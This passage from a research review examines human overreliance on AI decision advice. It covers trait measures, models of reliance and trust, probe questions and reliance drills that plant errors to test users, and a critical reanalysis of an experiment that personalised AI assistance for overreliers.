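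No trait was significant in more than one of these samples. Swaroop and colleagues tested six traits in the first 2025 experiment and seven in the second, and they describe no correction for multiple comparisons. With a standard correction, neither of the two significant results in the first experiment would remain significant, and in the second only Neuroticism and Actively Open-minded Thinking would. Actively Open-minded Thinking is promising, but only one experiment measured it.

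The results for Need for Cognition are in the same direction in three of the four columns, which suggests a weak link rather than none. The measurements were also crude. The studies used four questions to measure Need for Cognition. For all of the Big Five together, the time-pressure study used twelve questions and the 2025 study used ten. The second 2025 experiment also sorted people by their answers to two probe questions, while the first used ten minutes of behaviour, so their results are not strictly comparable. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that the link may also be weak because the puzzles are enough like a game to engage people who don't usually enjoy thinking hard.

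Adding Need for Cognition and Openness scores to the probe questions didn't improve the prediction of who was an overrelier.

Research on related behaviour is no more consistent. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a positive attitude to AI predicted how often people chose to use it, but Need for Cognition did not (p = 0.50). In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people with higher AI literacy were more likely to side with an AI against experts, and highly agreeable people tended to keep to the experts' view. In the second 2025 experiment, however, the overreliers were more agreeable. Agreeable people may rely on AI more or less depending on who else they can agree with.

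*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports how reliance on advice varied with both lasting traits and passing states. Participants were 0.36 percentage points less likely to change their answer after seeing advice for each extra year of age, and 0.49 points less likely for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. A 30-year age gap therefore matters about as much as a 22-point difference in confidence, and confidence can change by that much from one question to the next. More open people also relied on advice less (p = 0.035). These figures include both correct and incorrect advice, so they measure overall reliance rather than overreliance.

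Questions about the session gave more consistent results than questions about personality. After both 2025 experiments, overreliers reported putting in less effort and feeling less that they had chosen to do the task. They also reported less pressure, though this difference was significant only in the first experiment. The largest consistent difference was in perceived choice, at about 0.6 standard deviations, but a system that sorted people by that answer alone would classify only about 62% of them correctly. It would also have to ask after the session, when the answers may partly reflect how people had worked.

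Better questionnaires may improve estimates of overreliance. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) presents a 13-item scale specific to AI use, with items on whether people check that AI content is correct. Answers to its items are consistent with one another (α = 0.88), as are answers to the full 18-item Need for Cognition scale (α = 0.94). But this consistency doesn't establish that people who report checking AI content catch its errors.

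### Inferring reliance from ordinary use

A system can also track what people do with advice in normal use, but a person who gives the AI's answer may have reached it alone. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022) built a model that estimates how often this happens, so people don't have to give a first answer before they see the advice.

The model first uses questions answered without AI to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty. Together these give p, the person's chance of getting a particular question right alone. With L possible answers, and wrong answers equally likely, the chance of making the AI's mistake independently is

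c = (1 − p) ÷ (L − 1)

If the person's own answer differs from the AI's, they switch to the AI's answer with probability s. So when the AI is wrong:

chance of ending on the AI's answer = c + (1 − c) × s

Someone who is right 70% of the time alone and switches in 40% of disagreements has an overreliance rate of about 41% when there are 16 possible answers (c is 2%) and 58% when there are two (c is 30%). The rate is higher with two answers even though the person is no more willing to follow the AI. The model works backwards from the final answers to find the value of s that best explains them. It estimates s separately for different levels of the person's confidence and the AI's, and uses the whole group's behaviour to make the estimates for individuals more stable.

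Tejeda and colleagues applied the model to 60 people who saw advice together with distorted images like those in the study above. They compared the results with the behaviour of 75 other people who answered before seeing the advice, so that their switches were visible. The patterns were similar, with people switching more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident and when it was more accurate overall. Because the two groups contained different people, the comparison supports the model's description of the average user but not its estimate for any individual.

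Most participants also relied on the AI well. The average strategy beat between 87% and 97% of possible strategies, depending on the classifier, and only a few individuals did badly, so personalisation would have had little to correct on that task.

The method doesn't expose users to planted errors, but a quarter of the images came without AI help, and the model requires the right answers. In Schoeffer and colleagues' terms, the method measures the quantity of reliance more than its quality. It assumes that, at given levels of confidence, a person is as likely to switch to a wrong answer as to a right one.

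It also treats a person's strategy as fixed. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) lets the strategy change by using a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from visible behaviour. The unseen state is the user's level of trust, which can be low, medium or high. The user's background and the first task determine the probability of starting at each level. After each decision, trust may move to another level, depending on the next task and on whether the AI was right and the user accepted its advice.

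Suppose that users with low, medium and high trust accept advice 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, and that a new user is equally likely to be at each level. The predicted probability that they accept the first recommendation is 60%. If they do, high trust becomes three times as likely as low trust, and the predicted probability of acceptance rises to 70%, assuming their trust hasn't changed. If the user then learns that the recommendation was wrong, the model updates the probability of each trust level again before the next case.

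Li and colleagues fitted the model to data from 245 people who judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person saw 20 cases, five of them with wrong AI advice, and learned the correct answer after each case. The model predicted decisions by people left out of the fitting more accurately than the alternatives, including standard machine-learning methods and a model of people weighing costs and benefits. Feedback affected its predictions more than the details of the case did. For example, users with high trust were about 15 percentage points more likely to keep that level of trust after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice.

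This makes it harder to sort users permanently into overreliers and non-overreliers, because some of what looks like a trait may be a response to the AI's recent record. The model also predicts acceptance in general, and it needs quick feedback that many workplaces don't provide. Li and colleagues used one model for everyone and left separate models for different types of user to future work.

*Mix and Match* treats the population as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using advice, and infers the types from limited data. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) start with an average model of how people judge cases unaided and adjust it to each person as they observe that person's decisions. They find that the same assistance affects people differently depending on their cognitive style. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (2023) is closer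 to what an assistance policy needs because its model uses past cases to predict whether a user will rely on the AI with a cue about the AI's reliability and whether they will do so without one. A system can then estimate what the cue would change.

More detailed models of the user soon become hard to compute. *More Than Irrational* (2025) aims to infer a person's hidden cognitive limits while they work, but exact inference is infeasible because the possible mental states multiply over time and the system has to simulate the person's thinking for each. Even a simpler model can't estimate an overreliance rate from ordinary use until there is data on which advice was wrong.

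## Testing users with deliberately wrong advice

A system can create that data with probe questions, for which it has the correct answer but deliberately gives wrong advice. The user's response shows immediately whether they accept the advice. Swaroop and colleagues tested this idea in the first experiment of their 2025 paper, using the alien puzzles and 147 online participants.

### Four kinds of probe question

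Participants worked for 20 minutes under time pressure. In the first ten minutes, every fourth puzzle was a probe, starting with the third. Each participant saw only one kind of probe, either easy or hard, with either AI-before or AI-after. Easy and hard puzzles look much the same, but a hard one lists several medicines that seem to treat more symptoms than the right one, and the participant has to rule them out one by one.

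The researchers expected easy probes to work better because almost anyone might accept wrong advice on a hard puzzle, but mostly people who weren't checking would accept it on an easy one. They also expected AI-before to work better, because people who have already solved a puzzle may reject wrong advice whatever their usual habits.

The researchers split participants into two equal groups by overreliance rate and tested how well the probes predicted each person's group. Easy probes predicted it better than hard ones (p = 0.015 after two probes). The timing of the advice made no significant difference (p = 0.45), although AI-after did slightly better. After two probes, the best type was an easy puzzle with AI-after, but it was significantly better only than a hard puzzle with AI-before.

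Two probes of this kind classified 92% of people correctly, after about six minutes on average. This is surprisingly high compared with the rough estimate of 82% for ten minutes of ordinary behaviour. Response times and overall acceptance of AI advice did not improve the accuracy of the probes, and neither did the personality traits.

### How far to trust the 92%

The paper's introduction describes the 92% as accuracy at predicting overreliance on later questions. But according to its methods section, a person's group depends on their overreliance rate over all questions in the first ten minutes. Those questions include the two probes, so a person's responses to the probes help determine the group they are used to predict.

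The deliberately wrong recommendations, or probes, probably account for a large part of each person's measured over-acceptance rate. Participants seem to have completed about 15 puzzles in ten minutes, including three or four probes. On the other puzzles, the AI's advice was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. If the system showed no advice on a third of those puzzles, each person saw only about three more bad recommendations. The first two probes would then supply roughly a third of the evidence used to assign a person to a group.

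Suppose that each person sees six bad recommendations, two of them probes, and tosses a coin to decide whether to accept each one. These people don't really differ, so nothing could predict their future behaviour better than chance. Yet the two probes would "predict" their groups with 66% accuracy, because accepting both probes counts towards being placed in the higher group.

The 92% may also come from a small sample. The researchers fitted a separate model for each kind of probe, and random assignment would put about 37 people in each group. If the figure describes only the best kind, it could be 34 of 37 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 79% to 97%. Choosing the best of four kinds after seeing the results also tends to exaggerate its accuracy, and the paper describes no test on new people.

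To see what two probes can show, suppose half of all users have an overreliance rate of 0.8, the other half have a rate of 0.2, and a user's two responses are independent.

| User's overreliance rate | Accepts both probes | Accepts at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 36% |

If the system labels people as overreliers only when they accept both probes, it correctly classifies 64% of overreliers and 96% of the other group, or 80% overall. If accepting one probe is enough, those two figures swap and overall accuracy is still 80%, the same as with a single probe. Using three probes and a majority rule raises accuracy to 90%.

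The second probe lets the system choose which mistakes to make, and the choice affects accuracy. In the earlier worked example, the AI was right on 30% of flagged cases, and withholding its advice from everyone gave 60% accuracy on them. Withholding advice only from users who accept at least one probe gives 60.2%. Withholding it only from those who accept both gives 56.9%, because the system then shows bad advice to more than a third of the overreliers. Perfect knowledge of the users would add 1.1 points to the 60%, and the better cut-off adds only about a fifth of that.

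Two probes do better when the two groups respond to them very differently. If overreliers accept 80% of easy probes and everyone else accepts 5%, labelling anyone who accepts at least one probe an overrelier classifies 93% of people correctly. So a true accuracy near 92% is possible, and easy probes are a sensible way to pursue it. But real users probably don't form two distinct groups. If overreliance rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two probes would put only 75% of people in the correct half, because many people would be near the dividing line.

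The probes also recommend only wrong medicines, whereas the overreliance rate includes second-best ones too. In the second half of the experiment, not-overreliers accepted 22% of the wrong medicines and 58% of the second-best ones. Someone can therefore reject every probe and still have a fairly high overreliance rate. A cleaner test would use the first two probes to predict how the same people respond to ordinary bad advice later in the session.

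### Reliance drills

Outside an experiment, somebody has to decide which errors to plant and what happens when a user misses one. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure for organisations and compares it to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff.

Their definition of overreliance is stricter than the usual one. A person overrelies when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better on their own. Accepting a wrong diagnosis doesn't count if the person would have made an equally bad one unaided. This avoids the problem of coincidental agreement, but it requires an estimate of how well the person performs alone. Drills address this by using tasks that people normally do well and giving AI advice that is clearly worse than their usual performance.

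A drill has five steps:

1. Investigators choose the error. It must be serious enough to matter but not too obvious. If they can't tell in advance how bad an error has to be, they can plant several of different severity and see which ones people miss.
2. They assess the risk and decide whether to run the drill during real work or in a separate training environment.
3. They run it, either by editing the AI's answer or by instructing the model to make a mistake. Users pass if they report the error.
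4. They check for harm, including effects on morale, and debrief the users.
5. They respond to any overreliance they find.

Hunter and colleagues suggest starting with a simple warning. People who keep failing might take a course on techniques such as checklists and guided reflection. If many people fail, the problem may be how the organisation uses the AI. The organisation could then add safeguards to the decision process or, in extreme cases, remove the AI. Swaroop's group used probes to decide what assistance each person would see next. A drill could serve that purpose too, but as proposed it is meant to change the user or the workplace.

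In the main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in every thousand contains a planted medical error. A doctor who answered 50 emails each working day would see about one planted error every four weeks. Seeing two would take about eight weeks, compared with six minutes in the puzzle experiment, and the doctor's habits could change in that time.

Nobody yet knows how well drills work. Hunter and colleagues outline a trial that would divide at least 150 medical students into groups with no AI, ordinary AI assistance, or AI assistance with one or two drills and feedback, but they report no results.

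### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used a similar method for decades. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security screener notices it. No system tells the screener that the bag is safe, so the task doesn't test responses to AI advice. But it provides far more evidence than any study of probe questions on how many planted tests it takes to judge a person.

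*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. It estimated reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them instead of chance. Roughly dividing people into two performance groups usually requires a reliability of at least 0.7, and decisions with consequences for individuals require at least 0.8. On average, reaching 0.7 took 125 images per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481.

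Two probes look hopelessly inadequate by comparison, but the number needed depends on how much people differ. If one test has reliability r, then k tests have reliability

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This formula fitted the airport data well. In that data, a single image had a reliability of about 0.02, because most screeners found nearly all the planted items. For the invented users with overreliance rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a single probe has a reliability of 0.36. Two probes raise it to 0.53 and five to 0.74, while reaching 0.9 takes sixteen. So even when users differ this much, two probes don't meet the standard for dividing them roughly into groups.

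The difficulty of the tests also matters. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, found that seven months of data on cabin baggage could not reliably distinguish one screener from another, because nearly everyone found the planted items. A harder set of images, used for checked baggage, produced consistent scores within a month or so. This is consistent with the finding that easy probes work better, because in both cases the useful tests were those that some people passed and others failed. An easy puzzle separates participants in this way when some of them aren't checking the advice at all.

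Scores on planted images also predict performance with real objects. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. The odds of finding the real item were nearly half again as high for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. Screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so the scores are better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many weapons they would miss.

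Planted tests may also make users better at catching errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) ran four laboratory experiments in which students searched for letters that appeared in only a tenth of the displays. Adding displays that always contained a target made the students better at finding the rare letters. In the last experiment, detection rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. The improvement was clear for the letter that appeared often in the added displays (70.5% to 78.9%) but not for the other letter (66.9% to 69.9%). If the same holds for AI errors, planting wrong doses might make a doctor better at spotting wrong doses, but not at noticing that the AI has overlooked an allergy.

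Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted threat images, compared with airports that hadn't. The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planting test cases did not improve cancer detection over having two people screen each case. Using two readers is a demanding comparison because a second reader is expensive, and the result leaves open whether planted cases help someone who works alone.

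If probes make all users more alert, part of their benefit does not come from personalisation. A study that gives probes only to the personalised group would therefore overestimate the benefit of personalisation. To avoid this, the system needs to give the comparison group the same probes without using their answers to personalise its advice.

### The risks of planting errors

A user may act on a planted error before anyone can stop them. Airports largely avoid this danger because the planted weapon exists only in the X-ray image. A screener who misses it lets through a bag that was almost certainly harmless, and one who reports it learns immediately that it was fake and must check the bag again without it. Wrong medical advice is more dangerous because it can replace advice that would have helped. Hunter and colleagues would therefore block outgoing emails during a drill and let doctors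 suspend drills when a message is urgent. For work in which a mistake could be catastrophic, such as nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a training environment, even though people may behave differently there.

Probes make the AI's advice less accurate on average, even when nobody acts on them. An AI that normally scores 0.70 on the alien puzzles averages about 0.53 if every fourth recommendation is a planted error. That is tolerable for a few minutes in an experiment, but a system used at work would have to use probes sparingly or on practice cases, where they only take up users' time.

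Probes also involve deception. An employer can reduce the problem by telling staff that tests will happen without saying when. Airport screeners, for example, know that planted images are used to monitor their performance. People may then be more careful than usual, so their measured overreliance could be too low, but the system can still compare users if everyone has had the same warning. Consent is harder to justify if someone can lose their job over a failed test. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and European rules require extra training for those who score too low. Two probes are far too weak a basis for such decisions by the standards that Buser and colleagues cite. Using probes to choose between AI-before and AI-after is easier to defend, since a mistake harms the user less and the system can correct it later.

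Staff may resent the tests. Hunter's group warns that people could become anxious about being tricked, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Debriefing may help, and staff don't always dislike such tests. In research that Becker's group cites, screeners said that planted images made their work more engaging.

Noticing planted errors could make people trust the AI less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 577 people, using an AI set to fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks. People used the AI less when they saw more errors, but errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is mildly reassuring about easy probes, but the number of probes seems to be the greater concern.

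Planted errors may also lower the wrong users' trust in the AI. Careful users notice the error and conclude that the AI is unreliable, while overreliers accept it and, without feedback, never find out. Telling users afterwards that the error was deliberate lets careful users discount it and shows overreliers what they missed. But it also teaches users to expect tests, which will slightly change what later tests measure.

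Users who learn that they accepted deliberately wrong advice may overcorrect and start rejecting good advice. The evidence from visual search is mixed. In Becker's experiments, false alarms stayed below about 2%, but the letters were easy to tell apart. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but also increased false alarms. Debriefings can remind users that the AI is often right, but a system should also measure whether they still accept good advice.

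Probes alone can't show whether someone who rejects every planted error is checking carefully or ignoring the AI altogether. The difference matters because a careful checker should keep getting advice, while someone who ignores it gains nothing from it. Checked-baggage screening solves a similar problem by including harmless bags among the test images, which shows how often each screener raises a false alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger found large differences between screeners. The equivalent for AI advice would be to mix the probes with questions that have known answers and on which the AI is right. These questions add information without deceiving anyone about the answer.

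Professionals may recognise a fake case. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that doctors would know whether a patient was real, and baggage screeners can often spot a planted image. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images, and 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, some weapons seemed to pass through a solid object, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

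The same three researchers tested 83 other screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Weapons that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to spot, but they appeared in only about one image in six, so they distorted the scores slightly. Without them, the share of planted items that screeners miss would rise from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

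A drill can use a real patient's case and change only the AI's advice. The doctor then has few clues that it is a drill other than the error they are being tested on. But if they miss the error and the safeguards fail, the patient could be harmed. Invented cases are safer but easier to recognise as drills.

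## The experiment that personalised assistance to overreliance

Once a system has sorted its users with probes, it has to give the two groups different assistance that helps them. Swaroop and colleagues tested this in the second experiment of their 2025 paper, with the same alien puzzles and timers as before. They recruited 652 people online and kept 526, removing 112 who failed the practice questions and 14 who answered too quickly or seemed distracted. Participants began with a random type of assistance on each puzzle. After two easy probes with AI-after, which took about six minutes, the system labelled each person an overrelier or a not-overrelier. It then randomly assigned them to one of four assistance policies for the rest of the 20 minutes.

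### How the researchers chose the policy

The personalised policy depends on three yes-or-no facts: whether the user is an overrelier, whether the AI is uncertain about its recommendation, and whether the puzzle is hard. These make eight possible states. For each state, the researchers picked AI-before, AI-after or No-AI using data from the time-pressure study, in which Swaroop and colleagues gave some participants a random mix of all three. They chose the type that gave significantly higher accuracy in that state, or the fastest type if accuracy was about equal.

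Where neither rule produced a clear winner, they used off-policy evaluation, which uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would have worked. For each earlier participant, they drew puzzles at random and looked up the assistance the candidate policy would give. They then drew one of that person's real scores from the same state with the same assistance. Averaging these scores over puzzles and people gave the candidate's estimated accuracy. They ran the procedure five times to reduce noise and kept the policy with the highest estimate.

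| User | AI certain, easy puzzle | AI certain, hard puzzle | AI uncertain, easy puzzle | AI uncertain, hard puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrelier | AI-before | AI-before | No-AI | No-AI |
| Not-overrelier | AI-after | AI-before | AI-before | AI-before |

Not-overreliers see even the uncertain recommendations, because the researchers expected that ruling out a wrong medicine would complete part of the puzzle.

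This table is based on little data. About 46 people got the random mix under time pressure, and each completed about 22 puzzles. If the researchers used only those people, they had about 200 answers to puzzles where the recommendation was wrong. That is about 17 for each of the 12 combinations of user, difficulty and assistance, so another sample could easily have produced a different policy.

### Results

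The experiment compared the personalised policy with three others. The maladaptive policy gives each user the assistance meant for the other group. The AI-before policy uses AI-before on every puzzle, as most decision-support systems do. The random policy keeps choosing a type of assistance at random for each puzzle.

Swaroop and colleagues had already tested every policy except the random one in the second half of their first experiment, after sorting people by their actual overreliance rate. They considered that comparison underpowered because each group had only about 70 people. Overreliers scored 4 points above the AI with the personalised policy, 2 above with the maladaptive policy and 3 below with AI-before. The difference between personalised and AI-before was not significant (p = 0.07). Not-overreliers did best with AI-before, scoring 8 points above the AI compared with 3 above with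 the personalised policy, but that difference wasn't significant either.

The larger second experiment gave clearer results. Judging by the degrees of freedom, its policy comparisons included 498 people, 226 overreliers and 272 not-overreliers.

| Measure and group | Personalised | Maladaptive | AI-before | Random | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy relative to AI, everyone | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
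| Accuracy relative to AI, overreliers | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.10 | < 0.001 |
| Accuracy relative to AI, not-overreliers | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Seconds per puzzle, everyone | 42.2 | 38.7 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 0.006 |
| Seconds per puzzle, overreliers | 32.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 39.1 | 0.01 |
| Seconds per puzzle, not-overreliers | 50.6 | 39.8 | 43.5 | 48.6 | < 0.001 |

The personalised policy improved accuracy only for overreliers, who gained 6 points over AI-before (p = 0.006) and took hardly any longer. Over all participants, it was no more accurate than AI-before, although the paper's abstract reports better team performance. The random policy also withheld advice from overreliers, but regardless of whether the advice was right, and they finished 10 points below the AI.

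Swaroop and colleagues predicted that the personalised policy would be at least as good as the others for not-overreliers. These participants averaged 4 points less with the personalised policy than with AI-before. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't confirm the prediction, because the published standard errors are compatible with a true difference from about 10 points less to 2 points more.

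They were also slower with the personalised policy, at 50.6 seconds per puzzle against 39.8 with the maladaptive policy (p = 0.0002) and 43.5 with AI-before (p = 0.02). A caption in the paper wrongly states that the personalised policy reduced their response time. AI-after alone could account for the 7-second gap with AI-before. The personalised policy uses AI-after on about 40% of puzzles for this group. In the time-pressure study's random mix, AI-after took 23 seconds longer than AI-before, so using it that often would add about 9 seconds per puzzle on average. Not-overreliers in the first experiment showed no such slowdown, although there were only about two dozen of them per policy.

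### A system that knew when the AI was wrong

The biggest limitation is that the system counted the AI as uncertain when its recommendation was wrong, and as certain when it was right or second-best. So the policy for overreliers hid every wrong medicine and nothing else. Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model may not estimate its own uncertainty this well. No ordinary system could come close to identifying its own errors this accurately, and one that did could simply warn the user.

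Hiding only wrong advice makes it easy to beat the AI. The AI's average score of 0.70 comes entirely from its right and second-best recommendations, so a participant who followed all the advice shown would match the AI on those puzzles and gain extra points for any correct answers on the fifth of puzzles shown without advice. In the time-pressure study, people working without AI under time pressure scored 0.51. At that rate, a participant who followed all the advice shown would score about 10 points above the AI, slightly more than either group averaged with any policy. Overreliers beat the AI by only 3 points, so they must have rejected some good advice or done badly on their own.

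In the theory section's worked example, there was no benefit to knowing the user once the AI's accuracy on flagged cases fell to 20%. In the experiment, that accuracy was zero. Showing this advice to anyone makes sense only if a wrong answer helps people find the right one, as the researchers expected for not-overreliers. The results don't clearly support this. Not-overreliers averaged 8 points above the AI when the maladaptive policy hid the wrong recommendations. When they saw all the wrong recommendations, they averaged 5 points above the AI with the personalised policy and 9 with AI-before.

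Real uncertainty is much less informative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, and the AI was right on 46 of them. On those 46, Top-2 assistance raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. On the other 76, it made no significant difference, with an estimated gain of 5 points. Across all 122 questions, it raised accuracy by about 10 points on average, so a system that withheld it whenever the AI was unsure would have made people less accurate. A single recommendation with an explanation may mislead people more than Top-2 assistance does.

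The best fact-checking policy that Agarwal and colleagues found also shows people the AI's prediction on uncertain cases, although this helps very little. Overreliers in the alien puzzles got the opposite treatment. An uncertain prediction that is often right gives people more useful information than one known to be wrong.

Withholding advice can also produce new errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied clinicians using an AI that hid predictions likely to mislead them and told them it had done so. This undid part of the harm inaccurate predictions did to treatment decisions, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present (false negatives). An average accuracy score like the one in the alien puzzles wouldn't show this shift between kinds of error.

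### How much knowing the user added

None of the four policies hides wrong recommendations from everyone. Swaroop and colleagues don't estimate how such a policy would have done, but their published figures make it possible. Under the maladaptive policy, not-overreliers got exactly the assistance designed for overreliers. Combining them with the overreliers under the personalised policy gives the result of using the overreliers' policy for everybody:

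(226 × 0.03 + 272 × 0.08) ÷ 498 = 0.057

The comparison is fair because the system labelled people based on their probe answers, and policies were assigned at random. The other rows below use the same method.

| Assistance | Accuracy relative to AI | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliers' policy for everyone | 0.057 | 36.5 |
| Personalised | 0.041 | 42.4 |
| AI-before for everyone | 0.036 | 37.8 |
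| Not-overreliers' policy for everyone | 0.014 | 44.7 |

Hiding wrong advice from everyone gives 2.2 points more than AI-before. Personalising gives only 0.5 points more than AI-before, because not-overreliers scored lower with their own policy than with AI-before. Personalising is also about 6 seconds slower per puzzle than hiding wrong advice from everyone, which matters because participants were trying to treat as many aliens as possible.

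The 1.6-point difference between hiding from everyone and personalising is about one standard error, and nobody has tested it. It could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish that personalisation did harm. But the experiment provides no evidence that using information about the user made the final decisions more accurate. The overreliers' gain is real, but the system could have produced it without that information.

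A better policy for not-overreliers would hardly change this. If the system had given overreliers their own policy and not-overreliers plain AI-before, which tied for the best result among not-overreliers, the average would have been 0.063, about half a point above hiding wrong advice from everyone. That is the most that knowing the user could have added in these results, and it is small enough to be an artefact of rounding in the published averages.

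A policy that adapts only to the case doesn't need a perfect error detector either. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, learn such a policy from people's decisions. Different people judge the same case with and without some supporting information, such as a model's prediction. The value of showing it is then

value of information = expected error without it − expected error with it

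The system estimates this value for each new case and shows the information where the value is positive. If there is a limit on how often it can do so, it starts with the cases where the value is highest. The estimate is for an average decision-maker, not a particular person. Estimating this value is more useful than only predicting the AI's errors, because the AI can be wrong on a case where nobody would believe it or right on a case where people don't need it.

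In two user studies, this rule did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information. Its advantage was larger on one task than on the other, and Giacchetta and colleagues suspect this is because people follow unrequested advice less readily. A rule of this kind would be much harder for a personalised policy to beat than AI-before on every puzzle.

### How early assistance may shape later behaviour

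The slowdown among not-overreliers surprised Swaroop and colleagues, so they ran an exploratory analysis of how these participants had used the advice in the second half of the session. They compared how often people accepted second-best medicines with how often they accepted wrong ones. Someone who checks that a medicine works but doesn't look for a better one will accept many second-best medicines and few wrong ones. Someone who ignores the AI will accept few of either, and someone who trusts it without checking will accept many of both.

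| Not-overreliers | Accepted second-best advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, overall | 58% | 22% |
| Experiment 2, random policy | 55% | 18% |
| Experiment 2, personalised policy | 51% | 41% |
| Experiment 2, maladaptive policy | 61% | saw none |

The pattern suggests that most not-overreliers checked the advice in the first experiment and under the random policy in the second. Under the personalised policy, acceptance of wrong advice was more than twice as high as under the random policy, and individuals differed much more. Some checked the advice, some ignored it and some accepted nearly all of it. Those who ignored it were much slower than the rest, which raised the average time.

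Swaroop and colleagues think that people settle on a strategy early and keep it. In the first experiment, everyone had ten minutes of mixed assistance, apparently long enough to learn to check the advice. In the second, the policy changed after about six minutes, and people adapted to the new one. Not-overreliers with the maladaptive policy learned to trust the advice they saw, which worked well because none of it was completely wrong. They also rated the AI much more helpful than those with the personalised policy did (0.73 against −0.03, on a five-point scale apparently centred on zero).

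A simpler explanation than learning is that the two policies differed in when they showed wrong advice. Both probes in the second experiment were easy puzzles with AI-after, so they identified people who reject wrong advice once they have solved an easy puzzle themselves. The personalised policy then showed these people wrong advice before they had answered, often on hard puzzles. Under the random policy, only about half of the wrong recommendations they saw came before their first answer. If they accepted 36% of those and none of the later ones, their overall rate would be 18%, as observed. That 36% is within the margin of error of the personalised policy's 41%.

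This would also fit the first experiment, where the researchers sorted people by their behaviour with both types of assistance. Its not-overreliers had already shown they could resist wrong advice in either form. Reporting acceptance separately for AI-before and AI-after would help decide between the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, a probe should use the same type of assistance that the system will show afterwards.

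Other research makes it plausible that assistance has lasting effects. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 289 medical students diagnosed simulated cases with AI advice, advice plus the AI's confidence, or feedback on who had been right. When the students later worked without AI, their accuracy varied with the kind of assistance they had received. However, the correct answer to all 30 test cases was "positive", so some groups may just have become more inclined to give that answer.

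Withholding some advice can also change how readily people accept the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave participants personal finance decisions with an AI that advised either every time or only sometimes. The AI skipped decisions at random and its advice was always sound, so any difference came from the skipped decisions and from telling participants that the AI advised selectively. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of the advice when the AI advised only sometimes, while those who didn't consider themselves knowledgeable tended to accept less.

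That result is stronger evidence for the value of knowing the user than any result from the alien puzzles, because the same policy moved two groups in opposite directions. But the relevant trait is how expert people feel they are, which a system can ask about without planting errors in its advice. Accepting more advice was also good for everyone in this experiment because none of it was wrong, but it could be harmful with an AI that makes mistakes.

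### Planning assistance over time

If early assistance does shape later behaviour, Swaroop and colleagues chose their policy in a flawed way. They used a bandit policy, which picks whatever works best on the current puzzle and ignores any effect on later ones. Their off-policy evaluation ignored such effects too, because it drew each answer without regard to what the person had seen before. It therefore could not have shown whether ten minutes of mixed assistance teaches people to check the AI's advice.

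They therefore suggest full reinforcement learning, in which a system also accounts for how its current choice will change the user's later behaviour. Such a system might use AI-after on the first few puzzles, even though it is slower, if that made the user more careful for the rest of the session. The researchers warn that learning from noisy human behaviour would be hard. Adding just the assistance given on the previous two puzzles would increase the number of states from eight to 72 and reduce the answers available for each combination with wrong advice from about 17 to about two.

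*When not to help* (2025) takes this approach with a model that infers how engaged the user is. Before each offer of help, it estimates how well the user would do alone and weighs the benefit of helping against the risk that too much help will make the user disengage. In simulations, it clearly outperformed both constant help and no help, but real users may not behave as the model assumes, unlike the simulated ones. In evidence from people, Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reports that policies learned by reinforcement learning often achieved complementarity.

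### Responses and related trials

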